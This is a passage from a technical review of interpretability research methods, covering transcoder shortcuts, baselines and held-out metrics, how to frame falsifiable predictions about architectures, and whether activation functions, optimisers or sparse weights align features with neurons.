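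The main evidence comes from a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Its first layer computes the two XORs and its second layer combines them. According to the longer version on the forum LessWrong, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced the output perfectly for all 16 possible inputs, but none of its second-layer latents was ever active. Instead, eight first-layer latents acted as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is "true" and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. A circuit based on this transcoder therefore has one step where the network has two. An ordinary transcoder, which can write only to its own layer's output, kept both steps.

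The shortcut incurs little penalty because one latent that writes to several layers is penalized less than a separate latent for each layer. A common version of the penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a latent's output directions. One latent that writes to four layers at strength 1 gives a length of √4 = 2, while four separate latents give a total of 4. If the design limits only the number of active latents, writing to extra layers adds no penalty.

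The evidence from real language models is indirect. In GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder often used more than three times as many latents per token in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders used similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions to the top prediction came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, but with ordinary transcoders they built up steadily over all layers.

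The two tools also led to different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B completes a well-known software licence with the word "sell". Ordinary transcoders found general latents for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". Suppressing them had a similar effect on an invented licence, which suggests that the model uses this general knowledge. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these latents, so its circuit looked like pure memorisation. Nobody knows how the model actually completes the licence, so the cross-layer transcoder's explanation could still be right in this case.

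Penalising each layer's output direction separately would be the most direct remedy, since it removes the discount. The study had not tested this, but a reader who tried it on another language model, Qwen 3, reported little difference in how the active latents were distributed across layers. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* raises a similar doubt about circuits extracted by pruning.

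### Which defences work

Null baselines guard against high scores that require no learning, provided the null removes what the metric is supposed to detect. For example, an autoencoder with a trained encoder is a weak null for sparse probing. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines on the same data and settings as any new design, and reporting the gap for each metric separately. However, null baselines don't guard against high scores that result from optimisation. An autoencoder with absorbed features, or a transcoder that has learned a lookup table, would easily beat a random one because it has learned a great deal.

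A held-out metric, one not used in training or selection, can reveal such shortcuts. In the bird experiments, the matching score of TopK autoencoders kept rising until the dictionary had 2,048 latents, but TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Practical tasks can also reveal shortcuts. Chanin cites studies in which classifiers built on latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression, and steering a model with latents worked less well than prompting it.

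A metric is no longer held out once developers optimise for it, as in Olah's proposed remedy for memorisation. At the repeated vector, each output of the original layer depends on one input, while each output of the memorising latent depends on all three. The Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes with each input, shows this difference, so comparing Jacobians is a good test of a transcoder. Olah also added the difference between the Jacobians to the training objective, and the memorising latent disappeared. A close match between Jacobians would be a weaker test of a transcoder trained this way, and Olah notes that a transcoder could in principle learn to manipulate its Jacobian.

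Networks and data with a known answer provide the strongest evidence, because they can show directly that an explanation with a high score is wrong. Tests on them showed that the autoencoders explained 71 per cent of the variance but found few of the right features, and that the transcoder skipped a step. Such tests are better at revealing failures than at confirming success. For example, TopK recovered nearly every feature in one artificial dataset, but fewer than half when some features were rare.

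## What makes a prediction about an architecture falsifiable?

A claim such as "skip connections make a network easier to interpret" cannot be falsified, because almost any result fits some meaning of "easier". In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) blamed reliance on intuition for illusory progress, using saliency maps and single neurons as case studies. They wanted researchers to turn their intuitions into clear hypotheses that could prove false. Claims that ReLU aligns features with neurons, or that sparse weights simplify a network's computation, also need to be turned into such hypotheses.

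### The parts of a prediction

An invented example shows what this involves. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to compute a change. Suppose a team believes that this makes a network easier to follow, because each layer edits the representation instead of rebuilding it. Before training anything, the team writes down the following:

| Part | The team's choice |
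|---|---|
| One design change | skip connections around every layer, with the same depth, width and number of weights |
| Mechanism and direction | a layer with a skip connection can preserve information by adding nothing, while a plain layer must learn to copy it, so training should raise the similarity of neighbouring layers more |
| Metric | CKA between neighbouring layers, averaged over the network |
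| Null baseline | the same networks before training |
| Control | plain networks with the same data, training steps and tuning effort |
| Matched performance | test accuracy within one percentage point |
| Threshold | an extra rise in CKA of at least 0.05 |
| Result that counts against it | a 95 per cent interval entirely below 0.05 |

CKA is invariant to rotation, which suits this claim because the claim is about which inputs a layer represents as similar. Comparing activations neuron by neuron would unfairly favour the skip connections, because they carry each neuron's value to the same position in the next layer, whereas nothing requires a plain layer to keep features in place.

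The metric also has to distinguish the claim from its rivals. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that a geometric argument predicts nothing until it specifies one quantity, such as intrinsic dimension or the angle between two subspaces. They illustrate rival readings with a neuron in a translation network that is active for male doctors. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, "doctor" and "male" describe the neuron equally well. Only examples of female doctors or men with other jobs can show which description is better.

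The team needs a null baseline because a skip connection raises CKA even when the weights are random, by adding each layer's input to its output. The team therefore scores each network by its CKA after training minus its CKA before. The networks must also match in performance, because deep plain networks are often harder to train and a difference in CKA could merely reflect bad training. If the final accuracies differ, the team will compare earlier checkpoints where they match.

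### How many networks to train

The threshold must be larger than the noise. For one network of each design, Chanin's minimum reliable difference at 95 per cent confidence is

t(0.025, 4) × s√2 ≈ 3.93s,

where s is the standard deviation between runs, estimated from five earlier ones, and t is the critical value of the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. If the team trains S networks of each design and compares the averages, the formula becomes

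t(0.025, 2S − 2) × s√(2/S).

More networks help twice, because the averages vary less and the estimate of s improves, which lowers t. With s = 0.02:

| Networks per design | Multiple of s | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (s from five earlier runs) | 3.93 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 2.27 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 1.46 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.019 |

For a claim about an architecture, s must be the spread between networks trained from different seeds. This spread includes the scoring noise and is usually larger than the scoring noise alone. Scoring the same network many times can't replace training several networks, because it reduces only the scoring noise. If training contributes a standard deviation of 0.018 and scoring contributes 0.009, the total is 0.020, and averaging five scores per network lowers it only to 0.018.

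If the true difference were exactly 0.029, the measured difference would exceed the five-network threshold only about half the time. The true difference would have to be about 0.04 for an 80 per cent chance of detection. Finding no significant difference in a small study therefore does not refute a prediction, so the team also defined what would count as a refutation.

### The verdict

With five networks per design, the 95 per cent interval extends 0.029 on either side of the measured difference. The team will count the prediction as supported if the difference is at least 0.05, since the interval then excludes zero, and as refuted if the difference is below 0.021, since the interval then excludes 0.05. If the difference falls in between, the prediction is unresolved and the team will need a new, larger set of networks.

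Suppose accuracies match, s is again 0.02, and the average CKA scores are:

| Design | Before training | After training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip connections | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Plain | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

The rises differ by 0.01, so the prediction has failed. Without the null baseline, the team would have reported a difference of 0.18 as a clear success.

Someone on the team might object that the networks with skip connections had less room to rise. Those networks closed 47 per cent of their distance to a perfect score of 1, while the plain networks closed only 22 per cent. This is a reasonable way to score the experiment, and it makes the prediction look right, but the team chose it after seeing the result. That skip connections help a network close more of the distance is therefore only a hypothesis to test on the next set of networks.

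### Predict, intervene, validate

*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, 2026) proposes a three-stage pipeline for claims about mechanisms. At the Predict stage, researchers derive a prediction from the mechanism, register it before generating the test data, and test it blind on networks they have not used before. At the Intervene stage, they change the supposed mechanism directly, for instance by editing weights or holding activations fixed, and check whether a larger change has a larger effect. At the Validate stage, they test whether the claim still holds under new conditions without readjusting any settings.

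To intervene on the skip connections, one could multiply the copied input by 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 in further sets of networks. If the mechanism is right, the extra rise in CKA should shrink with each reduction. To validate the result, one could repeat the experiment on another dataset with the 0.05 threshold unchanged.

Bugaud tried the pipeline on Elman networks, which are simple recurrent networks that process a sequence one item at a time. The proposed mechanism was a set of dimensions that the input does not affect. On 300 newly trained networks, the registered prediction had a precision of 97.8 per cent and a recall of 92.0 per cent. All 393 interventions on the mechanism broke the behaviour, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

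Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed their registered thresholds. Publishing those failures matters as much as publishing the successes. If 15 false hypotheses each had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, at least one would pass 54 per cent of the time, and a paper that reported only the passing hypotheses would look convincing. The pipeline also includes a power analysis for choosing sample sizes. The demonstration uses small networks with a sharply defined mechanism, and training 300 fresh copies of a large language model would be unaffordable.

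The Validate stage guards against claims that are too broad. *Combining Theory and Benchmarks for Length Generalisation* derived a certificate, computed from a recurrent network's weights, that guarantees correct answers on sequences far longer than those in training. The researchers turned it into a training recipe and predicted blind that the recipe would work in a new setting. All 20 networks trained with the recipe succeeded, compared with none of the 20 trained without it. But a claim about recurrent networks in general would have been false, because the certificate covered only one of 20 GRUs and none of 20 LSTMs, two recurrent designs that use gates to control what information they retain.

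### Four bars fixed in advance

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical bars before analysing a transformer with two layers and about 104,000 weights. The network reads sequences of three kinds of bracket and tracks how deeply they are nested and whether they match. Each bar guards against a different way in which an explanation of the network could be wrong:

| Bar | What it compares | Limit | First network | Four other seeds |
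|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | output probabilities (KL divergence, 0 if identical) | below 0.0001 | 0.00017 | 0.00002 to 0.00019 |
| Parametric | weights, after the best alignment (squared difference) | below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Causal | predicted and measured effects of replacing a component (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Predictive | predicted and measured effects of ablating a component (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

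On the first network, the explanation passed three bars and failed the behavioural one, at 1.74 times its limit. McCann acknowledges that the three passes are uninformative. The explanation consisted of the network's own weights with labelled roles, so the parametric difference had to be zero. For the causal and predictive bars, McCann had first predicted the effects with attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation, but its predictions correlated negatively with the measured effects in three of five networks. McCann then switched to integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along a path from the average activation to the actual one. That sum is mathematically equal to the effect of mean ablation, so the explanation could no longer fail these two bars.

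The prediction could have failed the behavioural test, but the test compared the network's outputs with the correct answers, so it measured how well the network does its task. Any other explanation that predicts the correct answers would have scored the same.

The real test was on the other four networks, which started from different random weights but shared the first network's input and output weights. Three of the four passed the behavioural bar, and all four failed the other bars, although the causal and predictive bars were the same measurement here. The networks behaved alike, but an account of one network's components did not predict the effects of ablating another's.

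These failures led McCann to hypothesize that the networks hold similar information in rotated coordinates. A sparse autoencoder trained on one network reconstructed another network's activations worse than outputting their average would. After a single Procrustes rotation of those activations, explained variance rose to between 0.976 and 0.990, close to its value on the network the autoencoder was trained on. On nine copies of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds, the same correction gave an explained variance of 0.85 to 0.99.

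The rotation is useful as a correction but weaker as evidence that the networks share features. In the small network, random vectors with matching mean and covariance scored 0.94 to 0.98, so good reconstruction is little evidence of which features are present. In a more direct check, which compared when each latent was active in two Pythia networks, rotation raised the average correlation from less than 0.08 to only 0.25–0.44.

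### Ratings of four families of methods

Lee and colleagues hold interpretability to three standards. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong, reproducible if it holds across runs and changes in the data, and predictive if it says what will happen under new conditions. They rate four families of methods:

| Family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
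| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention maps | no | no | no |
| Probing | maybe | yes | maybe |

Concept bottleneck models predict concepts that people have named, then base their answer on those concepts alone. Claims about these models are easy to test because a user can correct a wrong concept and see whether the answer changes, as a doctor might with a diagnosis. Attention maps, which show how much weight a transformer gives to each token, fail all three standards, and no family meets all of them.

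These ratings are judgements, and some are debatable. Autoencoders are rated "no" for reproducibility, which agrees with the low overlap between seeds that Paulo and Belrose found, but later work found that roughly half the latents in GPT-2 reappear in nearly every run. More fundamentally, Lee and colleagues define falsifiability as a property of claims, and one method can support both falsifiable and unfalsifiable claims. For example, "This latent represents deception" is hard to refute, but the same autoencoder could be used to make an easily refuted claim, such as "Ablating this latent will halve the rate of false statements on these 500 prompts, and ablating random latents of similar activity will not."

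### Arbitrary thresholds

The choice of 0.05 over 0.04 as a threshold is arbitrary, but fixing it in advance stops researchers from picking the value that suits their result. They can then check how much the result depends on the threshold. Mahale, whose circuit statements included a size class, moved the boundaries between the classes to as little as half and as much as twice their registered values, and also tried three equal groups. The share of conflicting pairs stayed between 70 and 74 per cent, so this conclusion does not depend on the boundaries.

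McCann's behavioural threshold is different, because setting it at 0.0002 would have turned the near miss into a pass. In such cases, readers need the measured value as well as the verdict. *LawKAN* (2026), which introduces a new type of network layer, reports near misses separately. Of its 130 registered predictions, 83 met their threshold, 29 were wrong, 14 had the right direction but fell short of the threshold, and four received no verdict. Counting the 14 near misses as successes would have raised the success rate from 64 to 75 per cent.

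### Freedom to explore

A stronger objection is that researchers can't register what they haven't thought of. McCann's rotation hypothesis came from looking at failed tests, and a rule against unplanned analysis would have prevented it.

Registration requires only that researchers label each analysis honestly, not that they have such a rule. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels every analysis as preregistered, post hoc with a rule written before anyone saw the result, exploratory, or a pilot. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports exploratory and post hoc analyses as descriptions of the results, not as tests. Researchers can also reserve some networks for testing predictions. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a language model's training, set aside three seeds whose networks nobody had evaluated or plotted, to test predictions registered for a replication.

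An exploratory finding can become a prediction for a new experiment. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) predicted that removing the blocks of ordinary neurons would hurt performance most on answers that a network must memorise. The performance gap was instead largest on query tokens with little context, and this failed prediction led to the paper's central finding. The researchers revised their account and derived a numerical prediction for another dataset before starting that run, and the results confirmed it.

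### When the metric may be at fault

A failed prediction can also mean that the architectural claim is right and the metric is wrong. The directions with the most variance dominate CKA, so in the invented example the plain networks' rise of 0.08 could come from a single direction that grew during training, even if their layers preserved no more than before.

If researchers can always blame the metric, no result will count against the claim. The best safeguard is to calibrate the metric before the test, on cases where the truth is known. The team could have built artificial layers that keep a known number of directions, noticed that the metric weighted directions unequally, and chosen one that weights them equally. Making this correction before the test matters because afterwards it is hard to distinguish from an excuse.

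Calibrating a metric requires cases that should score badly as well as cases that should score well. Chanin's perfect oracle scored below many trained autoencoders on SCR, which exposed a flaw in that metric. Chanin also built an autoencoder with random weights and the same L0 as a published one. It scored 0.744 on sparse probing with five latents, compared with 0.858 for the published one.

Researchers can register validity checks along with their predictions. *Natural Ungrokking* marks a prediction "unscoreable" if its measuring instrument or intervention fails a validity check, and never counts it as a pass or a failure. Its claims could still be refuted, and two of the seven results registered as decisive counterevidence did occur. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* likewise declared one registered test unscorable because its sanity check did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

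A metric that works on artificial data may still fail on a language model. A team can partly guard against this by registering the same prediction for a second metric with different weaknesses. If there are far more inputs than neurons, the second metric for the skip connections could be the mean canonical correlation, which weights every direction equally. The team would also have to state beforehand what it will conclude if the metrics disagree.

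## Does the activation function decide whether representations line up with neurons?

Researchers often interpret networks one neuron at a time, which works best if features line up with the neuron axes. The activation function might cause this alignment. Elementwise functions such as ReLU and tanh make the neuron axes a privileged basis, and training might pull representations towards those axes. A function that acts only on the length of the activation vector treats all directions alike, so it should not cause alignment. This prediction would fail if representations lined up with neurons under both kinds of function, or under neither.

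### Two versions of tanh

The usual tanh squeezes each neuron's value into the range from −1 to 1. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compares it with an isotropic version, which treats all directions alike:

elementwise: f(x) = Σ tanh(x · eᵢ) eᵢ,

isotropic: f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) x/‖x‖.

On the axis of neuron i, where x = αeᵢ and eᵢ is the unit vector along that axis, the elementwise and isotropic functions both return tanh(α)eᵢ. Off the axes they differ. For example, the elementwise function maps (3, 1) to about (0.995, 0.762), which increases the vector's angle from the first axis from 18 to 37 degrees. The isotropic function maps it to about (0.945, 0.315), which shortens the vector but keeps the angle at 18 degrees.

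Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, describe this difference in terms of what the next layer can undo. They look for matrices A that have a partner B with f(Ax) = Bf(x) for every x. The next layer's weights can cancel B, so applying A before the activation function need not change what the network computes. These matrices depend on the activation function:

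| Activation function | Changes that the next layer can undo |
|---|---|
| None | any invertible linear map |
| ReLU | reordering neurons, rescaling each by a positive factor |
| Elementwise tanh | reordering neurons, flipping their signs |
| Isotropic tanh | any rotation or reflection |

Godfrey and colleagues tested the ReLU case on a small image network. They transformed the input to one ReLU layer, froze everything before that point and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. A random rotation reduced accuracy clearly more than a random reordering and rescaling did. The later layers therefore depend on the neuron axes, but this does not show that concepts line up with those axes.

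### Network Dissection with rotated axes

Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection in 2017 to count the neurons in an image network that match a named concept. It uses images in which people have outlined objects, materials and other concepts. For each neuron, the method marks the image regions with the strongest 0.5 per cent of activations and compares them with the outlines of each concept:

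IoU = area in both / area in either.

In the original version, a neuron counts as a detector if its IoU with some concept exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since an overlap of 8 per cent is enough when the marked regions and the outlines of dogs cover equal areas.

To test for alignment, Bau and colleagues rotated the axes of a layer in AlexNet, an early image network, and again counted the directions that matched a concept. The further they rotated the axes, the fewer matches they found. A rotation preserves all the information in the layer, so the neuron axes must fit the named concepts better than random directions do. But AlexNet uses ReLU throughout, so this experiment could not show that the activation function was responsible.

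Godfrey and colleagues added the missing comparison by training a version of ResNet-50 without the ReLU that normally follows each skip connection. The share of interpretable directions fell with rotation in the ordinary network, as in AlexNet, but stayed flat in the modified one, as predicted. In ConvNeXt, a newer design with no activation function at that point, the share rose with rotation.

The modified ResNet-50 is better evidence than ConvNeXt, which differs from the ordinary ResNet-50 in many ways besides its activation function. However, both networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units before rotation, so there was less alignment to destroy. The rise in ConvNeXt is also unexplained, since rotation should make no difference if no axes are special.

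If ReLU fixes the axes, the neurons of two networks trained from different seeds should correspond one to one, apart from order and scale. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by stitching together pairs of CIFAR-10 networks with about 91 per cent accuracy. A connecting layer that could only reorder and rescale neurons reduced accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at all but one layer, and an unrestricted affine layer barely reduced it. Much, but not all, of the representation therefore corresponds neuron by neuron.

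### The Spotlight Resonance Method

Network Dissection needs labelled concepts. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tests alignment without them. The method takes two privileged directions and turns a cone through the plane they span. At each angle θ, the score is the share of activation vectors inside the cone:

SRM(θ) = (number of vectors with x · b(θ) ≥ ε‖x‖) / (number of vectors).

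Here b(θ) is the unit vector along the centre of the cone, and ε sets the cone's width. With ε = 0.9, the cone extends about 26 degrees to each side. If the activation vectors of a two-neuron layer point equally often in all directions, the cone contains about 14 per cent of them at every angle. If instead a quarter of them lie on each half-axis, the cone contains 25 per cent of them when it points along an axis and none when it points halfway between two axes. Peaks in this share along the axes indicate alignment, and peaks halfway between them indicate what Bird calls anti-alignment.

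Bird trained small autoencoders to reproduce handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset or photographs from CIFAR. Ordinary networks apply the activation function along the neuron axes, so Bird separated the two by applying a form of tanh along a rotated set of directions. Activation vectors should cluster around the rotated directions if the activation function causes the clustering, and around the neuron axes if those are special in themselves.

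Bird also left out normalisation and other parts of the design that might favour particular axes. In the main experiment, the activation function came only after the layer under study, so it could affect that layer's vectors only through training.

The clusters moved with the rotated directions. In a layer of 24 neurons, the score was close to zero before training and oscillated in step with the rotated directions afterwards. In a layer of 10 neurons, Bird found a clear signal for the rotated directions, one small peak for the neuron axes, and no signal for random directions.

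Other results are harder to interpret. When Bird used n + 1 evenly spaced directions in n dimensions for some activation functions, the smaller networks were anti-aligned and the larger ones aligned. Bird suggests that anti-alignment increases capacity, because a layer of 10 neurons has only 20 half-axes but 1,024 diagonals. This is plausible but does not explain why alignment differed between the smaller and larger networks.

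In several networks, a signal appeared only after Bird widened the cone, in one case to 53 degrees on each side. An even spread, which the random directions did produce, would still have counted against the prediction. But a signal is easier to find when both alignment and anti-alignment count as support and the width of the cone can change. Setting the width and the criteria for support in advance would have made the test stricter.

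### Comparing the two functions directly

Clusters follow the privileged directions when these are moved, but this does not show that the clusters would disappear without them. Testing whether they would disappear requires the isotropic function. For this comparison, Bird developed the Privileged-Plane Projective method, which also preserves vector lengths. It selects the vectors within about 41 degrees of a privileged plane, plots their two coordinates in that plane, and overlays the plots for all planes. Discrete clusters appear as narrow beams from the centre, and a continuous representation as a rounded cloud.

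Bird trained ten autoencoders on CIFAR, each with a layer of 18 neurons. They were identical except that five used elementwise tanh and five used isotropic tanh. Representations formed narrow beams in all five elementwise networks, mostly along the neuron axes or diagonals, while those in the isotropic networks stayed in smoother, rounder clouds. With two more hidden layers, the isotropic networks also developed some clusters, but mostly not along the neuron axes. This is compatible with the prediction, since the data may itself be clustered.

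The text also gives rough counts of the plotted points, which rose during training from about 2,000 to about 200,000 in the elementwise networks but stayed near 2,000 in the isotropic networks. The contrast between the two functions is large, though the hundredfold rise probably exaggerates the change, because an image close to one axis counts in all 17 planes that contain that axis.

Bird repeated the comparison with Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero and, unlike tanh, has no upper limit. Again, only the elementwise version produced beams, although the isotropic version's clouds were more clustered than with tanh. This makes it less likely that the result depends on a peculiarity of tanh.

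A few isotropic networks showed faint hot spots along the neuron axes. Bird attributes these to overlaying the plots, because each axis belongs to many planes and the same chance fluctuation therefore appears repeatedly. Similar spots appeared when Bird measured the same networks along rotated axes, which supports this explanation.

This is good evidence that an elementwise function can cause alignment in small autoencoders, because the comparison changes only one thing and could have shown the opposite. The main weakness is that the conclusion rests largely on looking at plots. A stronger test would choose one metric in advance, such as the mean SRM score on the axes minus the mean score halfway between them, and report how much it varies across seeds. It would also have to show the effect in networks with many more than 24 neurons per layer.

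### Softmax linear units

Anthropic had already tried to use the activation function to align features with neurons in language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function in the MLP blocks with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x),

where softmax turns the values into positive shares that sum to 1. A large value on one neuron survives almost unchanged, so (4, 0, 0, 0) stays roughly the same. A feature spread over four neurons shrinks, and (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This should encourage a network to give each feature its own neuron.

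Three of the authors judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model they came from. For each neuron, they spent one or two minutes reading the texts that activated it most strongly, and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 to 60 per cent. In the largest model, with 64 layers and about 50 billion weights, the share was 42 per cent with SoLU and 33 per cent without. With 60 neurons per model, the 95 per cent interval for that difference runs from about −8 to +26 percentage points, so the largest model provides little evidence of a benefit.

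SoLU alone made the models perform like ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding LayerNorm after it restored performance but complicated the interpretation, because LayerNorm rescales each vector to a standard size and can enlarge the spread-out features that SoLU has shrunk. Elhage and colleagues suspect that superposition continues in these small activations, where an evaluator looking at the examples that activate a neuron most strongly would miss it. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU showed about half the gain in interpretability, so the activation function was not responsible for all of it.

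They later became more pessimistic about their metric. A neuron can have one clear meaning when it activates strongly and several others when it activates weakly, especially if the design encourages this. The experiment supports the prediction that an activation function can affect which features get large activations on single neurons, but it doesn't support the claim that the function removes polysemantic neurons.

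### Special axes without an activation function

In a transformer, the residual stream is the running sum to which every layer adds its output. Some of its coordinates have values up to 20 times larger than any other. This is unexpected because no activation function acts on the stream directly, and layers read from it and write to it through linear maps, so its axes should be arbitrary.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million weights. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had values beyond ±6 on at least one token. For a measure that needs no such threshold, they used the kurtosis of each activation vector's coordinates:

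kurtosis = average of (xᵢ − x̄)⁴ / (variance of the xᵢ)².

If features point in random directions, the coordinates follow a bell curve and the kurtosis is about 3. A single outlier raises it sharply. If 1,279 coordinates follow a bell curve with variance 1 and the last one is 20, the kurtosis is about 74. The residual stream's kurtosis was far above 3, but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. A kurtosis far above 3 indicates a privileged basis, but a value of 3 doesn't rule one out, because it can also occur when many features are active at once.

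The researchers first suspected that LayerNorm caused the outliers, because it treats the axes slightly differently from other directions. The outliers remained when they replaced it with a version that treats all directions the same. They then tested whether the limited precision of computer arithmetic was responsible by inserting fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers during training. The rotations made almost no difference to the loss, so the model does not need special axes to work well. When all the connections shared one rotation, the outliers disappeared from the residual stream but appeared in the rotated coordinates that the layers used. They almost vanished when each connection had a different rotation.

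This left the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, as the most likely cause. Most language models are trained with Adam, which scales each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's own gradient. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Plain gradient descent changes the first weight three times as much as the second, while Adam's first step changes both by the same amount. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees, taking Adam's first step and rotating back changes only the first weight. Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of axes, even though the problem is the same.

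Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the privileged basis in the residual stream to the Adam optimizer. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent, whose steps do not depend on the axes. According to Caples, one of its authors, a model trained with stochastic gradient descent has no privileged basis in the residual stream.

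Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, found the same dependence in attention heads. A head's attention scores depend only on the product of two weight matrices, so rotating both together leaves the scores unchanged. Singh trained pairs of transformers that initially differed only by such rotations. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products differed by 56 per cent. Under gradient descent, and under a version of Adam with one shared scale for all weights, they diverged no more than rounding errors would explain. This shows that Adam's solutions depend on the axes, but not that features with a clear meaning line up with them.

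The activation function is therefore not the only possible source of special axes. Bird avoided this complication in the spotlight experiments by using gradient descent with momentum, which does not depend on the axes. In a language model trained with Adam, the activation function and the optimizer can both produce alignment, and observing alignment is not enough to tell which one caused it.

### Neurons as a basis for circuits

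Within the MLP blocks of a language model, an activation function acts on individual neurons, and a linear map then mixes the neurons' values to produce the block's output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compared circuits built from the neurons with circuits built from the coordinates of the output. When Llama 3.1 8B had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have", the circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller.

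This fits the prediction, and the paper suggests the privileged basis as the reason. But each layer also has more neurons (14,336) than outputs (4,096). Comparing the neurons' activations with a rotated version of them would be cleaner, since the number of coordinates would stay the same.

About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, and ablating them removed it almost completely. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder latents were no smaller, but only with the attribution method RelP, which replaces the network's non-linear steps with linear approximations when calculating gradients. With integrated gradients, the usual method, latents gave somewhat smaller circuits. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) has since extended the search to other behaviours.

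Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured how often transcoders use features that match individual neurons, even though a transcoder learns its own dictionary and isn't trained to match them. They counted a latent as a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both had a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with those of a single neuron. Across 13 published transcoders, neuron features typically accounted for about half of all latent activations in late layers, but for few in early ones.

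Most of the features that reappeared between training runs were neuron features. In a dictionary of about 32,000 latents, about 9,800 had a close match in a run with another seed, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. This is stronger evidence of alignment with neurons than a small circuit, because the transcoders could have learned other directions. But transcoders are trained to reproduce the layer's output, which is a weighted sum of neuron activations, so copying neurons can lower their training error whether or not those neurons have a clear meaning.

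### Alignment and meaning

Bird looked for meaning in the privileged directions by measuring alignment separately for each class of image. Some directions appeared to respond to sky and water, to vehicles or to eyes, while others did not distinguish between the classes. The examples are weak evidence because Bird picked them by hand and named them by looking at which classes activated them, and Bird calls the finding preliminary.

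The main spotlight experiment also shows that strong alignment with a direction does not guarantee that the direction is meaningful. In some planes, the cone contained about 90 per cent of the digits when it pointed along a privileged direction. A direction that nearly all digits share probably does little to distinguish a 3 from an 8.

In language models, the answer depends on which activations one examines. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents when only the strongest activations were used, but noticeably harder over the full range. They also looked for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best transcoder latent responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. The neuron axes may therefore suit a network's computation even though many specific concepts are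 spread over several neurons.

The number of interpretable neurons can change even if the network's function does not. Suppose 4 of a layer's 10 ReLU neurons are interpretable. Duplicating those four and halving the outgoing weights of all eight leaves the function unchanged, but 8 of 14 neurons are now interpretable, so the share rises from 40 to 57 per cent.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, study such changes in networks with one hidden layer. They prove that a broad class of these changes amounts to adding, duplicating and rescaling neurons, and that two networks with exactly the same function can have nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices. Under certain conditions, choosing the solution with the smallest weights makes the geometry unique. The number of neurons would still not be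 fixed, because splitting a ReLU neuron into two weaker copies changes neither the geometry nor the sum of squared weights.

Isotropic functions allow even more freedom in the choice of axes. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (Bird, 2026) factors a layer's weight matrix as W = RΛQᵀ, where R and Q are rotations and Λ has non-zero entries only on its diagonal. Since isotropic functions commute with rotations, the neighbouring layers can absorb R and Q. Each neuron in the simplified layer then receives input from just one neuron in the layer before. Doing this to every other layer removes nearly half the weights of a large network without changing what it computes. In such a network, the share of neurons that match a concept and the number of non-zero weights both depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

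## Do sparse or modular weights make a network's computation simpler?

In a network with an elementwise activation function, the neuron axes are not arbitrary, so the number of non-zero weights is a property of the network itself. If most weights are zero, each neuron connects to only a few others, so a researcher should be able to trace a behaviour through a small part of the network.

The metric is the size of the smallest circuit that reaches a target loss on a task after researchers ablate the rest of the network. The prediction fails if sparse networks need circuits as large as those of equally good dense networks, in which nearly all weights are non-zero. The measured size is an upper bound on the true minimum, because researchers can't test every possible circuit.

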